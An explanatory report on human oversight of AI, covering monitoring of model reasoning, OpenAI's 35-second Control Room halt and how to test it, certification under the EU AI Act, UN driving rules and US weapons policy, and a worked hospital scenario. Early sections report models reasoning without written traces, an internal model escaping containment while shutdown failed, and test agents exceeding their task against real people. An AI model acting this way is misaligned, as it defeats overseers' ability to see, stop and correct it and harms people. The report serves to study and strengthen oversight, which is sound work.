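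Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems differ from decisions about a company's files. But deciding that two files with the same name are duplicates takes much less than 40 minutes, so an agent could easily do it without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

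Visible reasoning is still worth reading because a worrying passage is a good reason to investigate, but finding no such passage is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. For the file agent, the company should rely mainly on what happened to the files, which it can check without the agent's account.

### Testing a 35-second halt

When monitoring raises an alarm, someone has to be able to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system of the same name that tracks jobs using models on the company's research infrastructure. The system reportedly halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This claim is specific enough for a tester to disprove.

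Another Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the halt works. A job has to keep requesting output from the model, and once Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the servers refuse its next request. The delay occurs because the servers store permissions for a short time, so a stopped job may briefly still look authorised. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse requests by default.

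The report measures time from when Control Room receives the order, while OpenAI's page measures it from the decision to intervene. The difference matters if an employee decides to stop a job and then spends four minutes identifying it, because only the second measure includes those minutes. A tester has to establish which starting point OpenAI means.

An incident in September 2026 shows how much time can pass before those 35 seconds begin. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot from a restricted environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately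 ordered a working 35-second halt, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes, and the halt would have taken only 3% of that time.

People may also need time to decide. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is false before a flagged process is stopped, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI could therefore keep to both limits and still take more than half an hour from alert to halt, so the total time matters, as it did for the robotaxis.

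In 35 seconds, the file agent could move another 350 files. Its effects may also continue after the model stops producing output. If the agent has already started a separate program to move the remaining files, that program may keep running.

To check the claim under load and in new environments, an outside tester would need:

- a written definition of the events that start and stop the clock
- harmless test jobs of every kind that OpenAI runs, including long ones and ones that start other programs
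- permission to order halts at times the staff don't expect, including nights and the busiest hours
- enough simultaneous jobs to match the heaviest real load, and the ability to halt many at once
- logs with matching clocks from Control Room, the model servers and the environment in which the agent acts
- permission to disconnect or switch off Control Room and see whether output really stops
- a complete inventory of the places where models run, to look for jobs that Control Room doesn't cover
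- staged alerts, to time the people as well as the software
- the right to repeat the tests whenever OpenAI adds a data centre, a type of job or a new tool.

The tester's own environment has to be secure as well. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind, then tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming them. A halt test can use a harmless task, such as sorting dummy files, as long as the tester can see when the last file moves.

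Because 35 seconds is meant to be a maximum, a single halt that takes 50 seconds disproves the claim. Successful halts make it more plausible but can't prove it. As with the seeded errors, 299 successes in a row would support a claim that 99% of halts finish in time, but only if they come from separate halts. If one order stops 299 jobs at once, the tester should count them as one trial. A success on a quiet Sunday is also little evidence that staff could stop thousands of jobs as quickly in an emergency.

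The claim covers only OpenAI's research systems. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI says it has other arrangements for taking its public services offline in an emergency, so the office manager can't use the 35-second figure to judge how quickly she could stop the agent on her company's drive. She can find out by running the agent on a folder of dummy files, pressing stop in the middle of a job and timing how long the files keep moving. She should then repeat the test by withdrawing the agent's access to the drive instead, because the company controls that access itself and may need to withdraw it if the stop button doesn't work.

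## Certification, its limits and the choices when oversight cannot be confirmed

Unlike the office manager, who can test her own stop button, a patient whose head scan an AI tool has just marked "clear" has no way to test the tool or its oversight. Patients and passengers have to rely on someone else having approved the system and the people who oversee it. The EU's AI Act, the UN's new rules on driverless vehicles and the US directive on autonomous weapons each provide for such approval, but they differ in who gives it, what evidence it requires and which later changes require it to be reviewed.

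### The AI Act approves a stated purpose

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU, it has to show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. A provider of biometric systems needs an outside assessor, known as a *notified body*, unless it has fully applied the harmonised standards. AI in products that already need a safety approval, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product. For a tool that reads head scans, this normally involves a notified body.

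The assessor works mainly from the provider's documents, which include test results and the provider's own view of which oversight measures the system needs. Nobody has to visit a hospital where doctors use the tool.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change to the system that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

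The invented hospital did not change the tool when it extended version 4.1 to the night shift, so whether the law treats the move as new depends on the tool's intended purpose. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the instructions say the tool is for radiologists, the junior doctor's use is outside the assessed purpose, and the hospital may have taken on the provider's legal duties by giving it to her. If they say the tool is for hospital doctors, the night shift is within that purpose and the move does not reopen the approval, even though her chance of noticing a missed bleed is the same as under the first wording.

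The Act also requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance after the sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must tell the provider about risks it notices, and suspend use of the system if its risk seems unreasonable for its purpose. These duties could expose a problem on the night shift even though the software never changed, but only if someone discovers the missed bleeds.

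The EU has postponed these rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private hospital that stays on version 4.1 might therefore never need an AI Act assessment for its tool, but the tool would still need approval as a medical device.

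### The UN rules approve a company's argument

The driving rules that the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A co-chair of the group that drafted them explained this in March, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

UN News reports that the rules require audits of the manufacturer's *safety management system*, its procedures for finding and reducing risks over a product's whole life. The manufacturer must also show, through simulation, track tests and real-road trials, that the car drives at least as well as a competent human. The simulations must themselves meet credibility criteria.

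A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the hospital's night shift, the main claim might be that at most two patients a year have a bleed that the tool missed and nobody corrected. Beneath it would come three supporting claims:

- the tool misses about 20 bleeds a year at night, according to tests on the emergency department's own scans
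- the staff correct at least 18 of them, according to seeded-error tests and staged phone calls
- the conditions of those tests still hold, according to the rota and the scanner's log.

This layout makes a poorly supported claim easy to find. If the evidence for the second claim came from radiologists working during the day, an assessor could reject that claim and accept the other two.

In most countries that apply the UN regulation, a national authority approves each type of vehicle. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes a companion regulation that has the same main elements and suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under UN vehicle regulations generally, a manufacturer tells the authority about any change to an approved type, and the authority decides whether the approval still covers the changed type.

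The reports from vehicles in service matter more for oversight, because they can reveal trouble when the manufacturer has changed nothing. Waymo's backlog in San Francisco came from a power cut and a large fleet, and a rule that applied only to new software would have covered neither. But the reports arrive after the event, so to catch such a problem beforehand, the assessor would have to ask how many remote agents are on duty and what happens when half the cars need one at once. Fixed tests would be easier to check than a safety case, but manufacturers could tune their cars to pass them, and no list of tests could cover every road.

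### The weapons directive approves the weapon with its operators

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops use it, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research for the second approval. At the second review, they check that the weapon's interface, the doctrine for using it and the operators' training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. The directive also requires realistic tests that include an enemy who adapts, and the military services must certify that operators have had the training. The AI Act's assessment doesn't require a similar demonstration with the deployer's own staff.

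The Department of Defense requires a new senior review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. After smaller changes, testers check that critical safety features still work. The department also requires a programme to monitor changes in the environment, the data and how people use the weapon. Under these rules, the hospital's move to the emergency department would probably count as a new environment. But the list of changes that trigger a senior review doesn't mention new operators, so replacing radiologists with a junior doctor on the same ward might not trigger one.

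Many weapons are exempt from review by the senior officials. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, provided the systems target objects rather than people. The exemption is understandable, since a crew facing a missile needs the defence to work at once, but it means the officials don't review the systems whose supervisors have the least time to step in.

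Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, because an operator selects their targets. Just Security points out that some weapons can work fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For those weapons, the exemption is justified only if the operator actually selects the targets. If a tired operator accepts every target the software proposes, the weapon still officially counts as semi-autonomous, and no senior official has checked whether the operator is exercising judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. That would make it harder to approve a drone without reviewing the software that chooses its targets.

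The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Secretary of Defense must then tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days what the weapon is, why it needed a waiver and how long the waiver should last, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants waivers to be rare and the reviews to be transparent.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. Congress may also act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's defence bill that emphasises human judgment and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize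 uses" of the technology.

Practice may differ from any of these texts. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines cover more than the directive, so the report doesn't prove that anyone skipped a senior review.

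| | Who approves | Main evidence | What reopens the approval | Would the hospital's night shift reopen it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | The provider or a notified body | Technical documents and test results | A substantial modification | Only if the stated purpose excludes it |
| UN driving rules | Usually a national authority | Audited management system, safety case, tests | A change to the approved type; possibly poor results in service | Perhaps, once someone reported missed bleeds |
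| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials, twice | Realistic tests, demonstrated training and interfaces | A substantial change in algorithm, mission, environment, targets or countermeasures | Probably, because of the new department |

### What a certificate leaves out

Under the AI Act, the provider certifies a design, and the deployer is legally required to assign suitable people to oversee the system. A notified body can check that the instructions call for a trained doctor, but not that one is on duty at 3 a.m. This division of labour is sensible because certifiers can't inspect every hospital, but it can leave nobody responsible for testing the tool and the doctor together.

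A provider could narrow this gap without much effort. Its instructions could state who took part in its oversight tests and how many scans they read an hour, so that a hospital could see whether its staff and workload are similar. It could also supply seeded scans for hospitals to use in their own tests.

Another weakness is that an approval covers the intended use, while actual use drifts. Radiologists who looked at every scan when the hospital approved the tool might, a year later, look closely only at the flagged ones, and nobody would report the change because nobody decided to make it. Providers also have a reason to describe the purpose broadly, because a broad purpose attracts more buyers and leaves fewer uses outside it. Certifiers reply that a broad purpose needs broad evidence, and that the Act makes providers consider misuse they could reasonably foresee. These safeguards work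 if the assessor insists on them. If a tool is meant "for hospital doctors", she should ask for test results from the least experienced doctors who are likely to use it, at the hours when they are likely to be alone.

Certifiers also lack finished standards. The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, so one assessor might accept a detection rate of 60% while another might require 90%. The US military has a similar gap. The June memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for national security AI, which they may not publish in full. Certifiers can argue that an imperfect assessment now is better than none until 2028, and that standards improve when people try to apply them. That seems right, provided the assessor states on the certificate what they accepted. A hospital learns much more from "radiologists caught 90% of seeded errors by day" than from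 "human oversight is effective".

Certificates also go out of date. Notified bodies issue them under the Act for up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the uses in Annex III. If night scans increase by 10% a year, the doctor has 61% more to read after five years. Certifiers can audit the provider in the meantime and authorities receive incident reports, but audits and reports are better at finding faults in the product than a gradual decline in the doctors' checking. It would help to tie the certificate to operating conditions as well as a date, so that it lapsed for any hospital where, for example, the doctor regularly had more than two head scans an hour.

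When a certified product turns out to be faulty, the provider can usually repair or withdraw it. The June memorandum restricts this for US national security systems. It requires contracts or other measures to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing an AI system that troops depend on, unless the government knows and approves. Otherwise, a supplier could switch off equipment in the middle of a battle. But a company that discovers a dangerous flaw then has to persuade officials to act, so the Pentagon needs a fast way to receive and respond to such warnings.

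### Ben Green's case against requiring oversight

The criticisms so far assume that requiring human oversight does some good, even if certifiers check it badly. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies on how governments use algorithms.

His argument begins with an algorithm that people would be reluctant to let a government agency use without human oversight, for example because it makes serious mistakes about who should receive benefits. A policy then allows the agency to use it as long as a person oversees each decision. Research shows that people often miss the algorithm's errors or override it when it is right. The agency therefore gets much the same decisions as it would without the overseer, but the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to use.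 When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

This argument assumes that agencies would stop using some of these algorithms if they could not cite human oversight to justify them, and that assumption is hard to prove. If agencies would use the same algorithms anyway, weak oversight may still be slightly better than none.

Green proposes to shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to adopt an algorithm. Before adopting one, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed the justification and approved.

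Other scholars accept much of the evidence but would rather improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers are effective when they have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help identify the specific failure, which an employer may be able to fix. The Polish job centre advisors had too little practical power. An exhausted night doctor may have too little control over her own attention, and staff whose targets reward volume may lose the right intentions.

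Johann Laux takes human weakness as a starting point in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Democracies limit terms of office, make people decide together, and require reasons that others can challenge, so that they don't depend on finding trustworthy rulers. Laux would design oversight on similar principles, so that it still works reasonably well when an overseer is careless or has bad incentives. In a job centre, this might mean that advisors rotate, a panel decides disputed cases, and an unemployed person can appeal against both.

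These views are partly compatible, because a redesigned form of oversight could pass the test that Green demands. But an agency that wants to improve its oversight gradually will usually keep the system running while it learns, whereas Green would keep the system out of use until the evidence exists.

Green's rule seems the better default for the government decisions he writes about. A welfare agency that waits a year for an algorithm that finds overpayments mostly loses money it may recover later, but if it doesn't wait, it may bill people for debts they don't owe, and those people never agreed to the experiment. The rule is harder to defend for a medical tool that may already be saving lives, and whether to apply it there depends on how well doctors would do without the tool.

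### After a failed test

Suppose the hospital tests its night doctors with seeded errors and finds that they catch 60% of the bleeds the tool misses. With 20 such bleeds a year, they would catch 12 and miss 8, four times the limit of 2 that the hospital set beforehand. Suppose also that without the tool, the doctors would find 170 of the year's 200 bleeds, including 15 of the 20 that the tool misses. The table compares the hospital's choices, assuming that the doctors always accept a correct flag from the tool. The numbers are again invented.

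| Choice | Bleeds a year that nobody catches | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on unchanged | 8 | Patients face more harm than the hospital said it would tolerate |
| Restrict the tool: doctors record their own reading before they see its result | 5 | Doctors lose the time they save by looking at the tool's mark first |
| Add staff: an on-call radiologist rereads the "clear" scans at night | About 2 | About 213 hours of reading a year, from home and at night |
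| Stop by default: no patient leaves on a "clear" result until a radiologist confirms it | About 2 | About 18 bed-hours a night, and later treatment for some bleeds |
| Add an automatic safeguard: a second program checks the "clear" scans | About 4 | About 160 more false alarms a year |
| Withdraw the tool | 30 | More missed bleeds, and longer waits for urgent scans |

A restriction helps only if whatever replaces the system does better than the system with poor oversight. In this example, switching the tool off when the department is busy, which is when doctors check it least carefully, would do harm. Say 80 of the 200 bleeds arrive in busy hours. The tool misses 8 of them and the doctor catches 2 of those, so 6 go undiagnosed. If she read the same scans alone, with the same 15% miss rate as in the rest of the year, she would miss 12.

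Requiring her to record her own reading before she sees the tool's result is a better restriction because it keeps a "clear" from influencing her, though the hospital would have to check that she doesn't look early.

The on-call radiologist brings the total down to the limit if she finds 80% of the 8 bleeds that the doctor and the tool both missed. The 80% figure needs its own test, because she will know that the doctor and the tool both found no bleed. She would read four or five scans on an average night, at 8 minutes each. If she also works the next day, some of the risk moves to the day shift. A hospital that can't recruit radiologists may not have this choice.

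Stopping by default needs no new staff, so the hospital could start the same evening. Patients with a "clear" result wait, perhaps four hours on average, until a radiologist arrives. The waiting can harm patients if it fills the department and keeps others in ambulances outside. Waymo's cars also waited for a person by default, and some blocked fire crews. The hospital should therefore work out in advance how many waiting patients it can hold and what it will do when it reaches that number.

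The second program reduces the need for human oversight but doesn't make the oversight better. If it finds half of the 20 missed bleeds, 10 are left for the doctor, and by the earlier formula she and her colleagues need to correct 80% of those instead of 90%. Her rate of 60% would still be too low. It may even drop, because bleeds that both programs miss are likely to be hard to see. Someone at the hospital would also have to watch for the second program's errors.

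Withdrawing the tool would leave 22 more patients a year with an undiagnosed bleed than carrying on unchanged, even though it looks like the cautious choice. The Pentagon recognises the same problem in its directive. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, rather than avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. That definition could excuse many failures, because the people who judge what is acceptable also want the mission to succeed. In the hospital, the people responsible for patient safety should make the comparison between withdrawing the tool and keeping it.

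The result depends heavily on how good the doctors are without the tool. Withdrawing it would be better than carrying on only if they found more than 192 of the 200 bleeds. This is plausible, because at the error rates in the two studies of residents mentioned earlier, doctors would make only 8 to 12 errors in 2,000 scans, including false alarms. The hospital can measure its own doctors' accuracy by having them read test scans without the tool, as it would to measure automation bias. Without this test, it can't tell whether withdrawal would protect or harm its patients.

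With these numbers, the hospital should probably stop by default at once and start looking for an on-call radiologist. If it needs to exceed its limit for a few weeks, it can borrow from the rules for US weapons waivers by writing down the reason and an end date and reporting both to someone outside the department. The manager who asks for the exception shouldn't also grant it. The hospital chose its limit before the test, and it should also decide by then how it will respond to a failure.

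### When nobody can run the test

Sometimes the hospital may be unable to test its doctors' oversight, because it has too few suitable scans for a seeded test or no spare staff to run one. It can then assume the worst, that the doctors catch none of the tool's errors, and ask whether the tool would still be worth using. In this example it would be, because 20 bleeds a year would go undiagnosed with the tool, against 30 if the doctors worked alone. But the case for the tool would then rest entirely on its own accuracy, and the hospital should tell patients and regulators so. If it presented an untested doctor as the safeguard, it would be doing what Green warns about.

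The worst case is unacceptable for some systems. If a realistic test doesn't show that a weapon's operator could stop a mistaken attack, the operator's presence is no reason to approve the weapon, and an error may kill people who had no say in its use. The military could use such a weapon only against targets and in places where an attack without effective supervision would still be lawful and acceptable, or not use it at all. Either choice may put its own troops in more danger.

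An employer whose software ranks job applicants may not be able to make the hospital's comparison, because nobody can say for certain which rankings are wrong. It can still make errors less harmful, for example by using the ranking only to decide whom to interview first, and interviewing everyone who meets the written requirements before it makes an offer. This takes more of the interviewers' time, but an applicant whom the software ranks unfairly low waits a few extra days instead of losing the chance of the job.
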